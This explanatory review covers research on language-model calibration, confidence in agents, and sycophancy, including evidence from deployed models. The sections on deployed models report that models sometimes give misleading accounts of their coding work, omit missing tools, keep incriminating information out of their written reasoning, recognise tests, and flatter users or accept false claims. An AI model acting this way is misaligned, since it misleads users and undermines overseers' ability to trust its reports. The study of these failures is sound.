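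Basing confidence on consistency is reasonable if a model has no better evidence. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 97% of the time on a set of questions, and that answer is right for 80% of them. If it gives the right answer 1% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.78$. Predicting 0.78 for every question minimises the squared error and gives good calibration, even though the model almost always gets a fifth of the questions wrong. On a new subject where only half of its most common answers are right, average accuracy would be 0.49, so the same prediction would be 29 points too high. The model's more consistent answers might still be right more often than its less consistent ones. This could explain why training sometimes improves discrimination on a new subject while making calibration worse, as it did on TruthfulQA.

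In arithmetic, the trained copy did recognise many of the questions on which the original model consistently chose a wrong answer. To find out whether arithmetic was special, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on exam questions. When they were trained on exam questions, it tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. Confidence therefore seems to track accuracy only if the model was trained on similar questions.

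Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn two skills. The first is detecting how undecided they are, which is possible for any question. The second is estimating how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. The researchers compare the first skill with human judgement, citing a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

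Familiarity with a kind of question may not fully explain the arithmetic result. The options were in random order and differed only in some digits, so a model would usually need some information about the right answer to recognise that its favoured option was wrong. Training on 108,000 arithmetic problems may have taught the copy to calculate better than the original. In that case, it would have been checking the original's answers rather than recognising the limits of its own knowledge.

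### How far the finding extends

The effect of similarity also appeared within the datasets. Yax and colleagues measured how close in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest 100 training questions. The further away a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). But about 62% of these questions were arithmetic, so the trend may depend heavily on the difference between arithmetic and other questions.

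The models' confidence began to track consistency early in training. On the exam datasets, the models later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the test topics. A developer who tests a model only on questions close to its training data could therefore greatly overestimate how reliable its confidence is.

Because the probe read the model's last layer, it might have picked up consistency from the scores that determine the answer. Yax and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the training with a probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency on exam questions. In arithmetic, confidence largely stopped tracking accuracy more closely than consistency, and Qwen3.5-9B's correlations were now 0.86 with accuracy and 0.88 with consistency.

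The models were small, with weights compressed to four bits, and gave direct answers to multiple-choice questions. A larger model that reasons first may detect a mistake it would otherwise make every time, and confidence stated after the answer can draw on more information than confidence stated before it. The study also relies mainly on correlations, which don't reflect the overall level of confidence and would stay the same if every prediction were 20 points lower.

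Other experiments also found that information about correctness transfers poorly between subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on models' internal states. The predictors transferred between datasets that required similar reasoning but gave inconsistent results across factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, training on whether answers were right lost its advantage over other methods when the test moved from trivia to biomedical questions.

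### Calibrating on one dataset and testing on another

If labels mainly teach a model about familiar questions, a method that depends less on them might transfer better. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* proposes one called CALM, which fine-tunes a model while also adjusting its logits. Instead of a single temperature, each token $y$ in the vocabulary has its own temperature $\tau_y$ and shift $l_y$:

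$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/\tau_y + l_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau_j + l_j}}$$

The training is *bilevel*, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem is ordinary SFT, which finds the weights that best predict the training answers for the current temperatures and shifts. The outer problem chooses the temperatures and shifts that maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which requires no correct answers. Maximising entropy alone would make every prediction uncertain, so the weights must also solve the inner problem. Solving it fully after every change would take too much compute, so CALM takes 20 training steps, uses the resulting loss as an estimate of the best achievable, and penalises weights with a higher loss.

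The main test with free-text answers used four models of seven or eight billion parameters, trained on PopQA and tested on 300 questions from TriviaQA. It measured calibration with *semantic ECE*, which treats the consistency of a model's answers across 20 samples as its confidence, so the test doesn't show whether the models' stated confidence is better calibrated.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral | Average |
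|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.072 | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| Penalty for low entropy | 0.075 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| CALM | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.072 | 0.037 | 0.067 |

Calibration-aware fine-tuning, which adds a calibration term to SFT, did worse than no calibration on three of the four models, even with its best setting for each model. CALM had the lowest average, but nearly all of its improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral, and a simple penalty for low entropy worked better on Vicuna. With only 300 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

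The comparison may also be unfair to calibration-aware fine-tuning. In the CALM experiments, its ECE was about 0.24 on exam questions, even after training on questions from the same collection. Xiao, Hou and colleagues reported a far lower ECE when they introduced the method, so the two versions may differ in some important way.

In a second test, a temperature fitted on one kind of data made calibration worse on another. The best temperature for Llama 3.1 on exam questions was 2.18, which lowers confidence. The best temperature on general instructions was 0.53, which raises confidence, and using it on exam questions increased the ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. CALM, also trained on general instructions, lowered the ECE on exam questions to 0.105, but its results varied a lot between training runs. Over three runs, Mistral's ECE averaged 0.149 with a standard deviation of 0.121, compared with 0.335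 before training, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to 51%.

When the researchers used labelled exam questions to fit the temperature, ordinary temperature scaling beat CALM on all four models. CALM therefore seems most useful when a developer can't get labelled examples from the intended use.

### Agents and the final outcome

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and responding to the results. Its confidence has to account for steps it hasn't taken yet. If a task needs 20 steps and each has a 98% chance of succeeding, the chance that they all succeed is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Agents can also recover from mistakes, so confidence in the current step may be a poor predictor of the final outcome.

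*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence in five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, without training them further. The models searched the web to answer difficult research questions, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the final step, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Its AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through, and still below 0.70 when the models were 90% of the way through.

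One reason is that agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, 87% of attempts included at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. One agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador grew less confident over four searches, from 70% to 55%, even though the fourth search combined its clues in a new way and led it to the right person. Its early confidence ratings were for searches it later abandoned. Li and colleagues found that deciding whether to start again based on the agent's final confidence worked better than intervening partway through.

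### Training agents to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to get a useful warning earlier. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. After the attempt, a Brier reward like the one in RLCR scores each step's confidence against the final outcome.

The first experiments used recorded attempts by Qwen2.5-7B in three text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The last column gives the AUROC of a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output:

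| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The formula works because failing attempts tend to go on longer, so an agent that has already taken many steps is probably failing. The formula beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. But after Hathidara removed what step number and length could explain, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, while the original confidence was close to chance. The agent had therefore learned more than to lower its confidence over time.

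Hathidara then trained agents while they acted in ALFWorld, using four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but this overstates the improvement because the agents learned to state much lower confidence in general. About 20% of attempts succeeded, and failed attempts were roughly four times as long, so only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agents' Brier scores over all steps were between 0.044 and 0.054, about what they would have scored by always stating 6% confidence.

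The first three steps give better evidence, because the step number barely predicts success there. AUROC on these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent rewarded only for success and for stating its confidence in the right format. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the agents' overall success rate hardly changed.

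Almost all of this gain came from telling easy tasks from hard ones. Hathidara found that training did not clearly help confidence separate successful from failed attempts at the same task, although few tasks had both. Similar training in TextWorld did improve this separation, but the trained agent's AUROC on early steps was still only 0.51. These agents had learned which tasks they tend to fail, which resembles the knowledge of familiar questions that Yax and colleagues described. A company could use this knowledge to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to choose between two attempts at the same task.

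Hathidara also trained a separate agent for each environment, so the study doesn't show whether an agent trained on household tasks could predict its failures in a game or a shop. The live experiment in WebShop was inconclusive because the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time.

### Predicting the outcome for a new agent

A separate program can also estimate an agent's chance of success, but it may be used on an agent it wasn't trained on. This change may be easier to handle than a change of subject if the two agents are closely related. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a confidence model alongside a model that answers questions. When the researchers paired the confidence model with versions of the answering model from other stages of training, its AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 and its ECE between 0.09 and 0.12. Results were less consistent with models trained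 longer with RLCR, possibly because that training changes a model's internal states more.

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) tested transfer between less closely related agents. The data were 4,989 attempts by ten models to fix problems in real software, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A predictor read each agent's actions and the resulting feedback, and stopped the attempt once its confidence in either success or failure reached 95%. Cao trained the predictor on attempts by nine of the models and tested it on attempts by the tenth.

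On average, the predictor was only 2 percentage points too confident when it predicted success. For GPT-5 mini, however, it predicted success on 235 attempts with an average confidence of about 97%, and only 78% of them succeeded. Part of this 19-point gap arose because GPT-5 mini succeeded less often overall than the models in the training data. Adjusting for its actual success rate reduced the gap to 14 points. The predictor was also about 11 points too confident when it predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training models, the sample of tasks and the confidence threshold.

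Most agents didn't have such large errors. Cao also trained predictors on eight models and applied each one to the remaining two. Calibration error typically differed between the two new agents by 2 points for predictions of success and 4 points for predictions of failure. The average can therefore be good even when the error for one agent is serious.

Neither large error clearly reappeared on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, but the evidence was limited. The predictor's confidence was never high enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini. It predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6 only 45 times, and its error there could have been anywhere from 11 points too low to 26 points too high.

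Cao recommends checking a predictor's calibration on each new agent before relying on the predictor to stop attempts early. A small check could be enough to detect an error as large as GPT-5 mini's. Among 40 predictions made with 97% confidence, about one should be wrong, but at GPT-5 mini's actual success rate about nine would be.

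## Evidence from deployed models and their users

The experiments described so far mostly used exam questions, trivia and invented user opinions. Evidence about real use comes largely from the companies that run the models, because outside researchers can rarely see users' conversations.

### Errors that users flagged

OpenAI tests its models on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures: the share of responses with any factual error, and how often the model repeats the error the user flagged. A model that replaces the flagged error with a new one improves only on the second measure.

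GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat flagged errors. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors. The gains were largest at settings where the models did little reasoning before answering, which OpenAI says account for the vast majority of use.

Blake's *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had an error rate of 16.7% on OpenAI's internal tests, down from 53.6%. These figures probably come from the flagged conversations, the only hallucination test listed in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Feedbagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that this older model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on prompts about subjects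 such as medicine and law.

Errors are much rarer on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for three older models:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 made 47% fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5.1 but only 27% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 made more of them than GPT-5 did. Comparing a model only with its immediate predecessor can therefore exaggerate long-term progress.

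OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher on flagged conversations than in normal use, since the sample includes only conversations in which a model got something wrong. The sample also misses errors that users didn't notice. Users are especially unlikely to flag a model for agreeing with their false beliefs, so the test is probably a poor measure of sycophancy.

Flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each make errors in 5% of conversations, but not the same ones. If the old model's errors are systematic, it will repeat nearly all of them on the conversations its users flagged, while the new model will get only about 5% of those conversations wrong. The new model would seem to have removed almost all the errors, even though it is no more accurate in ordinary use. OpenAI says only that the flags came from users of "prior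 models", so it isn't clear how much this effect favours GPT-6 Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding conversations flagged by the new model's own users would make the comparison fairer.

### Comparing one model with the next

OpenAI also tests whether its models are honest about their own work. In one test, a model does a coding task and then reports on it. Graders check the report for false claims, such as saying that the model ran a check when it didn't. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needs a search tool that isn't available, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was missing. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to elicit misleading reports, so these ratios may not hold in everyday work.

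The improvement didn't fully carry over to the next version. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

A more realistic test replays tasks that OpenAI employees had given its coding agent, Codex. On more than 54,000 of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 such flags, 36% fewer than the 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two counts are treated as independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 57%, because there were so few flags.

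Minor flags were far more common and give stronger evidence of a change. They fell from 19.7% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.8% with GPT-6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty was among the categories that fell most. Of these results, it comes closest to measuring calibration in real work, but it tracks whether a model hides its doubts rather than whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

The replay has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the graders missed. Second, the models sometimes recognised that they might be in a test. Their reasoning showed this in 8.8% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Excluding every task where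 any model showed such signs hardly changed the result for GPT-6 Sol, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

None of these comparisons shows which training step caused the difference. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from the mix of pretraining data to how answers were graded in reinforcement learning. The new model may also know more, which would reduce factual errors even without training to correct them. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train copies of the model with and without each change. Outside researchers can compare stages of training for open models such as OLMo 3, but not for closed ones.

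In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it praised any idea they had, even harmful ones. Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, an article in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate approval or disapproval of responses when training the update. This supports the view that preference training can cause sycophancy, although it is the company's own diagnosis and not the result of a controlled experiment.

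### How long known weaknesses last

Tests of many models over several years can show whether a weakness persists, but not necessarily why. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague selected 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. According to Gubailovsky, they gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. One prompt, which even strong models used to get wrong, asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

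Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared from new models after an average of about 16 months. The newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent papers. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic six weeks after researchers described the problem, but a tendency to stereotype Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Three weaknesses, including sycophancy, got worse.

The average of 16 months understates how long weaknesses last, because it seems to cover only those that disappeared. About 60% were still noticeable two years after publication, so a typical weakness lasts longer than two years.

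Some of the weaknesses that disappeared may also survive in other forms. The researchers reused published prompts, which developers could have trained on deliberately or by accident. A model that now counts the letters in "strawberry" correctly may still miscount them in another word, just as the models trained to ignore a suggestion placed before the question still followed one placed after the options.

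*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no increase in sycophancy from older to newer models. The study asked 102 models from 17 companies for advice on decisions where the user already leaned one way. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each first response. On average, every model gave more support than opposition, but newer models were no more one-sided than older ones. Measures of flattery and apparent agreement also showed no significant trend.

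The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A model could concede more often when a user disputes a fact and still give the same balance of advice. The second measure also counts some reasonable behaviour as sycophancy, since a user who favours a sensible choice should get more support than opposition.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reviews other reasons why results vary. Earlier studies had found more sycophancy in Gemini than in GPT-4o, and more in larger models than in smaller ones. Results also depended on the language and topic, on whether the prompt said "I believe" or "They believe", and on who the user appeared to be.

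Most researchers also test models through an *application programming interface* (API), a software connection that lets them run thousands of prompts and control settings such as the temperature. Most people use an app, where the company may add its own instructions or choose which model answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT had a router that sent each request to either a faster model or one that reasoned for longer. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. Test results for a single model can therefore differ from what app users see, and the app can change without a new model.

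### Conversations with misinformed users

Real conversations also last longer than most tests. *Generative AI Succumbs to Conversational Misinformed Pressure and Argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes a study of seven models in long conversations where the user repeated false statements or argued with increasing force. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer versions.

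GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. This fits the explanation that a model accepts a false statement more easily when it assigns the right answer only slightly more probability than the wrong one, though the Arizona researchers attribute the pattern to how much training data covers the topic.

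Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". A test that ends after one objection could record such a model as either firm or sycophantic. Training on single exchanges may also fail to prevent reverberation, because the model never has to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable model in the study, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Its ranking may therefore reflect the scoring more than how easily the model is persuaded.

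GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors on a second attempt. This is encouraging only if they also kept their right answers when asked to reconsider, because a model that changes its answer whenever someone questions it would do very well on a test that includes only its mistakes.

### What readers infer from the wording

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead users if they misread its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured this *calibration gap* by comparing a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They showed people the model's answer with an explanation.

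People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Their confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right than the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations expressed uncertainty in line with the model's internal confidence, people overestimated its accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

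Temperature scaling changes a number that most users never see, so it can't affect their trust unless the product displays that number or changes the wording of answers. Training that makes answers longer could increase users' trust in them without making them more accurate. A developer who corrects a model's confidence should therefore also check how people understand its answers.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method, RALC, that corrects the wording itself. Because readers interpret "probably" differently, it represents an answer's confidence as a range of perceived probabilities instead of one number. The range is a *Beta distribution*, which has a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$ that is higher when readers agree more closely. RALC has four steps:

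1. Several language models read the original answer and estimate how confident it sounds. Their estimates give $\mu$ and $\kappa$.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on answers marked right or wrong, corrects the mean and leaves the concentration unchanged.
3. RALC looks for hedging phrases with a similar mean and spread in a prepared list.
4. Another language model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

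For example, if an answer sounds 90% certain but similar answers are right only 60% of the time, the corrected mean is 0.6. "It's definitely Lima" might then become "It's probably Lima, though I'm not certain".

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models and three sets of questions. On questions similar to those used for fitting, it improved calibration by up to 58% and a new score, *faithfulness divergence*, by up to 66%. To compute this score, they treat the range of perceived probabilities as a prior belief, update it with whether the answer was right, and measure how much the belief changes:

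$$\text{FD} = \kappa \cdot \text{KL}(\text{belief after} \,\|\, \text{belief before})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and lower scores are better. With a concentration of 10, an answer that sounds 90% certain scores 0.05 if it is right and 3.74 if it is wrong.

The score isn't a proper scoring rule, because it can favour wording that is too cautious. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, wording that conveys 90% confidence has an expected score of $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 3.74 = 0.42$, while wording that conveys 80% at the same concentration has a lower (better) expected score of 0.29. Some of the 66% improvement may therefore come from softer wording in general, so the calibration results are easier to interpret than the change in score.

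A larger limitation is that language models interpreted the hedging phrases. One model worked each phrase into a set of statements, and others judged how confident the statements sounded. The method allows for human judges, but the models' ratings alone can't show whether people would read the phrases the same way. Terranova and colleagues' survey of native speakers also suggests that even perfectly chosen words can convey confidence only roughly.

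### Testing a correction on real users

A convincing field test would randomly assign users to one of two copies of the same model, one with the correction and one without. It would need to:

- check a random sample of responses from both groups, instead of waiting for users to flag errors
- hide from the graders which model wrote each response
- count costs as well as benefits, such as right answers withheld or valid corrections rejected
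- record how likely users thought the answers were to be right, and whether they acted on them

Such a test would require graders to check many responses because serious errors are fairly rare in ordinary use. If 5.8% of responses contain a major error, as with GPT-5.2 Thinking, graders would have to check about 5,800 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in that rate. Testing whether the correction works equally well for medical and legal questions would take about that many for each subject.

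OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a reduction of 64%. OpenAI then compared the two models on real traffic in early randomised tests. In a random sample of responses, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

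This is good evidence that an improvement on a fixed test can carry over to real use, at least in the short term. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from the sycophancy reward. The published figures also don't show whether GPT-5 became worse at accepting valid corrections, or whether its users made better decisions.

No developer or research group appears to have published a field test of sycophancy or calibration with all the features listed above. Companies that already run randomised comparisons could conduct one by giving some users a version of the model trained without the correction.
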